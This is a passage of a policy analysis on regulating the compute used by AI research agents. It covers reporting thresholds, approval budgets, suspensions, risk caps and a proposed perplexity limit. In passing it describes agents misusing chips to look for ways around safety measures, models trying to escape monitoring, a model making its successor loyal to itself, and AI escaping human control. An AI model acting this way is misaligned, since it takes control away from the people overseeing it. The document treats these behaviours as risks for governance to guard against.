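The cost of reporting is a reason to exempt small companies. Suppose the logging system and audits cost $5 million a year. Anthropic spent on compute at a rate of about $18 billion a year in the first half of 2026, so reporting would add about 0.03%. A start-up renting 2,000 H100s at $2 an hour each spends about $35 million a year, so the same system would add about 14%. A smaller company would probably pay somewhat less for reporting, but it would still need a way to log and classify its work.

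Any numerical threshold encourages companies to stay just below it. In France, where several labour rules apply once a firm has 50 employees, an unusually large number of firms have 49. If developers had to report once they used 10,000 chips for research agents, a company using 10,500 could avoid reporting by reclassifying 5% of the work as evaluations. Few companies would give up useful research to avoid filing a report, but more might do so if they expected the report to lead to an inspection or a limit. A threshold based on fleet size would be harder to avoid because a company would have to give up chips or hide them in an affiliate. Regulators could prevent companies from hiding chips this way by adding affiliates' chips together, as SB 53 does with revenue.

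Reports also need to be frequent enough to keep up with growth in compute use. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. If growth was steady, it was tenfold each quarter, or about 42% every two weeks. A company whose use grew at that rate could be just below a threshold of 10,000 chips in one quarterly report and near 100,000 in the next. Such growth can't last long, but quarterly reports could miss most of it.

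Requiring all large developers to report their research inference compute would probably work better than setting a threshold on it. A regulator could use the state laws' definition of a large developer and add any company with a fleet of, say, 50,000 H100-equivalents, to cover companies with many chips but little revenue. Each company would report even small amounts, so officials could see the compute grow from the start.

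### Public and confidential reports

Companies can include more detail in a confidential report because rivals won't read it. California allows only officials who need the summaries of risk from internal use to see them, and exempts the summaries from public records law. Maheshwari and colleagues would also keep most information about insider threats confidential, since it could help someone plan an attack. But the usefulness of a confidential summary depends on how well the agency can assess it, and Kwon and Casper note that California and New York require only summaries, without the underlying data or an independent way to check them.

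Publishing each company's figures lets outside researchers compare companies and notice when a number looks wrong. Officials could protect individual companies by publishing only an industry total, but this works poorly with so few developers. If only two companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. A more practical compromise would be to give the regulator detailed figures immediately and publish each company's totals a few months later.

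### Objections to compute reports

Frazier and Reddie (2025) argue in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* that compute is a poor guide to risk, because a small model in a sensitive setting can do more harm than a large general-purpose one. They would regulate AI according to how people use it, with particular attention to training data.

This is a good objection to using a model's training compute to predict harm from its use, but it has less force against reports on research inference compute, because AI research is itself a use and the compute shows how much of it is happening. Compute alone can't show whether the research is safe, though. A company running agents on 50,000 chips under close supervision might pose less risk than one using 5,000 chips with no monitoring, so a report should also cover oversight, including how often people review the agents' work.

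Companies may object that the reports would reveal their plans to rivals. If a company published its compute allocation every two weeks, a sudden increase in training could show that it had started work on a new model. Fist and colleagues consider such concerns manageable because they believe leading companies in the US and China already understand most of the general technical measures, and that the public interest in automated research outweighs the commercial sensitivity of company figures. They would still let companies withhold some details of important breakthroughs. Reporting in broad categories and delaying publication would protect companies further, but a delay would make the figures less useful to outsiders during a rapid acceleration.

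Others doubt that reporting changes much if a company faces no consequences for reporting a high figure. The penalties for not reporting are also small. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic spent about $2 million an hour on compute in the first half of 2026, so the maximum for a first violation would equal about half an hour of that spending.

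Reports can still affect how a company behaves. Dean and Larsen expect that chief executives and boards would check their companies' figures more carefully if they could be liable for errors. They acknowledge that executives could still lie, that employees could hide work from them, and that a company could gradually start classifying its work too favourably without anyone intending to deceive.

Companies would have a much stronger incentive to distort their figures once a cap depended on them, so figures collected earlier would also give regulators a more trustworthy baseline. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have that incentive, unless additional safeguards are in place.

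## When crossing a threshold should require approval or stop the work

A regulator could require a report, require approval or ban the work at the same number of chips, but mistakes do more harm as the rule gets stricter. If the research turns out to be harmless, a report has taken some of the company's staff time, an approval procedure has delayed the research by weeks, and a ban has prevented it.

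### The cost of a false alarm

A calculation with invented figures shows how much more certain a regulator needs to be at each step. Suppose a developer plans to double the number of its research agents, and the probability that this is dangerous is p. If it is dangerous and nobody intervenes, it causes $10 billion of harm.

- A report costs $1 million and lets officials prevent 10% of the harm on average.
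- An approval procedure costs $100 million, mostly in delay, and prevents 70%.
- A ban costs $1 billion in lost research and prevents 95%, since the company might break it.

The expected cost is the cost of the rule plus the harm that remains. For approval, that is 100 + 3,000p, in millions of dollars.

| Probability of danger | No rule | Reporting | Approval | Prohibition | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
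| 0.05% | 5 | 5.5 | 101.5 | 1,000 | No rule |
| 1% | 100 | 91 | 130 | 1,005 | Reporting |
| 10% | 1,000 | 901 | 400 | 1,050 | Approval |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,501 | 1,600 | 1,250 | Prohibition |

Reporting becomes the choice with the lowest expected loss when p, the probability that an expansion crossing the threshold is dangerous, passes 0.1%. Approval becomes the best choice when p passes about 1.7%, and a ban when it passes 36%.

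If the harm were $100 billion, these three probabilities would each be a tenth as large, and a ban would be the best choice at a probability of 3.6% or higher. People who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about the response. Someone who thinks automated research could end in human extinction will support a ban based on evidence that others consider too weak to justify one.

The number of chips running research agents is weak evidence of danger on its own. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that a threshold on training compute should serve as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and the same reasoning applies to inference. A compute figure may justify a report or a review, but it would rarely justify a ban by itself.

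Experts seem to hold a similar view. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). They generally wanted different metrics for different purposes, such as deciding whether a system needs closer scrutiny and whether its developer should add safeguards or pause. They widely agreed that nobody should use training compute alone to decide that a system poses an unacceptable risk. Most thought a company that crosses a threshold should disclose this publicly, but they didn't agree on what else it should do.

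The survey took place before agents did much research, and its compute questions were about training. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't ask whether thresholds were an appropriate tool at all. This may have suggested to participants that thresholds were appropriate, though some questioned that anyway.

### Approving work that never stops

A training run has a planned size, a beginning and an end, so officials can approve it as a project. The developer can estimate the compute in advance, and officials can check the figure afterwards. But research agents run continuously and keep starting new tasks. With about 30,000 of them working at once, as at Anthropic, approving each task would require tens of thousands of decisions a day. A regulator would instead have to approve a budget for a period, a class of work, or an increase.

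An approved budget might let a company use up to 20,000 H100-equivalents for research agents, averaged over any 30 days, for the next six months. Officials would know the most the company could use, and the company could plan its work. But companies would probably ask for more than they needed, to be safe. A better model could also make the same budget far more productive halfway through the period, so the approval should end early if the company starts using a substantially more capable model.

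Approving work by class would let officials concentrate on the riskiest research. They might let agents repair data-centre software without limit, but require an application before agents redesign training methods. Pre-registration, one of the verification methods Scher lists, would work this way. Companies would submit research plans before starting, and software could screen most of them quickly. US universities already review plans for research on human subjects, although much more slowly. Scher expects pre-registration mainly to prevent accidental violations, and to leave companies with fewer excuses for deliberate ones. He also warns that it is hard to predict where research will lead.

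Under a rule about increases, a company could keep the agents it already had but would need permission for a large increase, such as doubling them. A company whose use grew 100-fold in six months, as the share for internal coding did at OpenAI, would have to apply about every four weeks. If the rule instead allowed growth of up to 25% a month without permission, a company could still expand more than 14-fold in a year. The rule would also favour companies that already had many agents when it began. A company with 50,000 chips running agents could keep them all, while one with 1,000 would need permission to reach 2,000.

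A limit on total compute over a fixed period is probably best, because officials can check it against the logs that reporting already requires. They could add a stricter limit for agents that work on training methods.

### Applications, deadlines and suspensions

An application would have to describe both the compute and the company's control over the agents that use it.

| Part of the application | What the company would state |
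|---|---|
| Compute | Average and peak use, the period, and the total fleet |
| Models | Which models the agents run on, with test results for each |
| Work | The kinds of research, and the largest experiment an agent may start without a person's approval |
| Oversight | How often people review the work, what the monitors check, and who can shut the agents down |
| Misuse of compute | How the company would detect agents using chips for unauthorised purposes |
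| Contingency plans | What the company will do if a model turns out more capable than expected or tries to escape monitoring |
| Incidents | Any failures of control since the last application |

The entry on misuse of compute comes from *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which recommends that developers be able to detect when agents start unauthorised training runs or use a lot of inference to look for ways around safety measures. The detection tools should work even against agents that try to defeat them, unless the developer has strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy. Officials could test the tools by having an agent misuse some chips and timing how long the developer takes to notice.

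Lifland and colleagues proposed the contingency plans. They would also have companies give a named person the authority to withdraw a model that seems too risky. Outside assessors would need confidence that the company would follow its plans instead of ignoring warning signs.

The deadline could follow the model of US drug regulation, where a company may begin a clinical trial of a new drug 30 days after filing its plan unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. If silence means approval, officials can't block a company just by failing to reply. But an understaffed agency might let dangerous work through, and companies could make that more likely by filing very long applications. A compromise would treat silence as approval for small increases and as refusal for large ones.

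Thirty days is a long delay for a company whose use of agents is growing as fast as OpenAI's did, because that use would otherwise more than double in that time. The company could avoid most of the delay by applying before it reached its limit.

Officials also need a way to stop work they have already approved. The FDA can halt a trial by telephone and has 30 days to explain its reasons in writing. An order to suspend research agents should name the models and the kinds of work it covers, and let monitoring and customer services continue. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a company that catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself. Slowing all research would probably help, but withdrawing that model until the company has good safeguards is more important.

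Clymer and colleagues want developers to have their own plans for restricting agents after detecting suspicious activity and shutting them down if necessary. They also think governments might need new legal powers to intervene quickly when safety clearly requires it. To limit abuse of those powers, a suspension could end after two weeks unless officials produced evidence for extending it. The developer would have to preserve its logs, and the order would list what had to be fixed before the agents could start again.

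### Limits on compute, risk and capability

Research inference could have both an approval threshold and a prohibition threshold, as training does in the MIRI draft agreement. For example, a rule could require approval above 20,000 chips and ban anything above 100,000. Applications for amounts between the two would give officials more evidence about whether the ban was at the right level before any company reached it.

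Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project would start with the strictest measure, a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, because a pause is the easiest rule to enforce. The government would then replace it with either their minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research or their limit on the age of models used for research. If catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away, the government could skip the pause. Preparation would include disclosure of how companies allocate their compute, trial runs of the rules, and early vetting of auditors.

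This order may be the only one that a government caught unprepared can enforce, because a pause requires much less judgement from officials than an approval procedure does. However, it looks wrong if the main concern is the harm a false alarm would do.

The last step is a limit on risk itself, which Lifland and colleagues think would be the best option if a government could run it well. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk that a company's work would create over a coming period. The government would combine their estimates, and each assessor's weight would be the same for every company. A company could move quickly if it had a strong case that its work was safe, and would gain from using safer methods even if they were ten times less efficient.

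Their example limit is about a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. They suppose that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of permanently escaping human control. They think the limit might reduce that chance to about 40%. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the total risk would be about 42%. But a slowdown would lengthen the period. Over 30 months, the total risk would be about 60%, and keeping it at 40% would require a monthly limit closer to 0.6%.

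Lifland and colleagues set the 1% figure according to what they think the US could achieve without losing its lead over China, and would adjust it in response to what China did. They call the figure enormously high. By comparison, the US aviation regulator's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight-hour.

Probably no one could measure such a risk accurately enough to enforce the limit. Schuett and colleagues found general agreement that reliable methods for estimating AI risks don't exist, and METR's published assessment of companies' risks gives no numerical estimates. Assessors who can't tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk can still compare two companies or notice that a risk is rising. That may be enough to decide on an application, but it would be a weak basis for shutting down a company's research.

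IFP avoids some of this difficulty by proposing a milder consequence. It wants CAISI to write guidelines that include thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated research. If a company's work crossed one, the government would consider moving compute and staff to safety research, society's defences, or the wider use of existing AI. The guidelines would explain how to do this while keeping the companies commercially viable. IFP doesn't think today's automation justifies such a move, and Fist and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

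A conditional rule may be easier to agree on, since people who doubt that AI can take over research expect no company to ever cross the threshold. Because crossing it only requires officials to decide what to do, the threshold doesn't need to be much more accurate than one for reporting. The drawback is that officials can decide to do nothing, which is more likely if the companies affected are large and China is close behind.

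IFP leaves the thresholds for CAISI to define, but Clymer and colleagues offer two definitions from a two-day workshop of 20 experts. AI agents reach the first threshold when a company would lose more productivity by giving up agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. They reach the second when they can improve to catastrophic capabilities, such as the ability to cause tens of millions of deaths, within about a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the compute leading developers use for training.

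Before crossing the first threshold, developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they build their systems and be able to detect agents misusing compute. Before crossing the second, they should be ready to tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks and protect their software from theft by outsiders, staff and the agents. Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", and they don't propose a ban at either.

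The thresholds would also make poor legal triggers. No company will lay off half its researchers to test whether it has crossed one, so officials would have to rely on indirect signs, such as how much code agents write and how useful staff find them. But a regulator could still refuse a larger compute budget for agents until the company had the recommended safeguards in place, without deciding exactly when it had crossed either threshold. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safeguards take more than two years to prepare.

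### Pachocki's limit on prediction

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree to limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text or code. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities Pachocki associates with different scores.

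| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing before it answered |
| Below 0.8 | Large advances in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | New abilities that OpenAI can't yet identify |

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.7 means the model is on average about as uncertain as it would be between two equally likely tokens.

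Under Pachocki's limit, companies would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a stated milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out. After meeting the milestone, companies would agree on the next limit.

A limit on perplexity would restrict how capable a company could make the models its research produced, but not how many agents it used for that research. It therefore wouldn't loosen as models needed less compute to run, as a fixed cap on chips would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for tracking progress. He quotes a commenter who prefers it to compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

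Perplexity would be difficult to compare across companies because they train on different mixtures of data and divide text into tokens differently, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out. Companies would also need to test on a shared sample and keep it out of their training data. Perplexity may also miss large improvements from later training, so a company could stop at the limit and keep making its model better at research through reinforcement learning.

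The score doesn't show in advance what a model will be able to do. Pachocki says it wasn't obvious that these abilities would appear at the levels they did, so companies would have to choose the first limit without knowing which dangers lay just beyond it. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Pachocki named neither the first limit nor a starting date. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal also doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it.

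Pachocki doesn't expect voluntary restraint to be enough. OpenAI said in a September essay that it would unilaterally hold back further scaling when necessary, but that broader interventions were required. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* reports that Pachocki wants auditors, governments or international organisations to back shared safety requirements.

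### Objections to giving officials this power

The companies that need approval might gain influence over the people who grant it. They know more about the technology than officials do, pay better, and have much to lose from a refusal. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to press assessors to find their AI systems safe, and say it is difficult to build an institution that can resist. In the cost example, if this influence meant that requiring approval prevented only as much harm as requiring a report, approval would never be worth the delay. A regulator could protect itself by using several assessors, publishing the reasons for its decisions, and rotating staff among the companies they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978 and rotates them to keep them independent.

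Officials could also use approvals to punish a company they disliked, for instance by answering its rivals within a week and leaving its application until the last day. Lifland and colleagues think this danger is greatest with limits on assessed risk, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. A numerical cap gives officials less discretion, and if a company bribes them to overlook a violation, auditors can find the violation in the logs. Budgets for research agents fall between the two. Published criteria, a deadline and a quick appeal to a court would remove the easiest ways to discriminate, but a hostile official could still delay a company by asking for another test.

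Approval rules could put cautious developers at a disadvantage. A company that tests its agents thoroughly will find more problems to report than one that barely looks, and may get a smaller compute budget. To avoid this, officials could run the same tests on every company and treat poor testing as a reason to refuse approval. Voluntary restraint also disadvantages cautious developers, because a company that holds back alone will fall behind its rivals. A common limit such as Pachocki's would spread the burden more evenly.

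A ban might also come too late. Lifland and colleagues warn that if a government waits until AI can do all of a company's coding, it may have changed its mind by then, or AI may have passed more dangerous milestones before anyone agrees that it has reached the first. Suppose research agents become dangerous when they use 100,000 chips, and officials need 60 days to impose a ban after a company crosses the threshold. If the company's use grows 100-fold in six months, the threshold has to be about 22,000 chips for the ban to take effect in time. If officials need six months, it has to be 1,000. A threshold that low would apply to a lot of harmless work, which is a strong argument for starting the approval procedure early and having an emergency power that takes effect within days. Lifland and colleagues would begin with a moderate version immediately, so that officials gain experience before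 they need it.

Legal authority may be the most immediate problem in the US. Lifland and colleagues believe the federal government could already require companies to slow down with almost no technical preparation. But they acknowledge that some of their proposals may need approval from Congress, and an agency with the power to compel audits may need it too. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, but President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI, and a new law would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. An executive order would be quicker, but a court could strike it down or the next president could revoke it. Reporting requirements need the least new authority, and a ban would probably face the strongest challenge in court.

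Limits on research by AI systems may be easier to defend than limits on human researchers, an argument Scher makes about monitoring. Reading everything an employee writes or restricting what a scientist may study raises questions of privacy and free speech, while an agent has no such rights under current law. A cap on chips goes further than monitoring but still leaves people free to pursue and publish their own ideas. A company could reply that its employees use agents as tools to write code, and that a US appeals court held in 2000 that code is protected speech. That reply would be stronger against a ban on agents studying certain subjects than against a cap that applied regardless of subject.

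Prohibitions may also work less well on agents than on people. Scher guesses that if a treaty made frontier AI research a crime, effort on it would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, partly because researchers would fear prison and disgrace. If agents did the research, those penalties could deter only the people running them, and a handful of people could direct thousands of agents.
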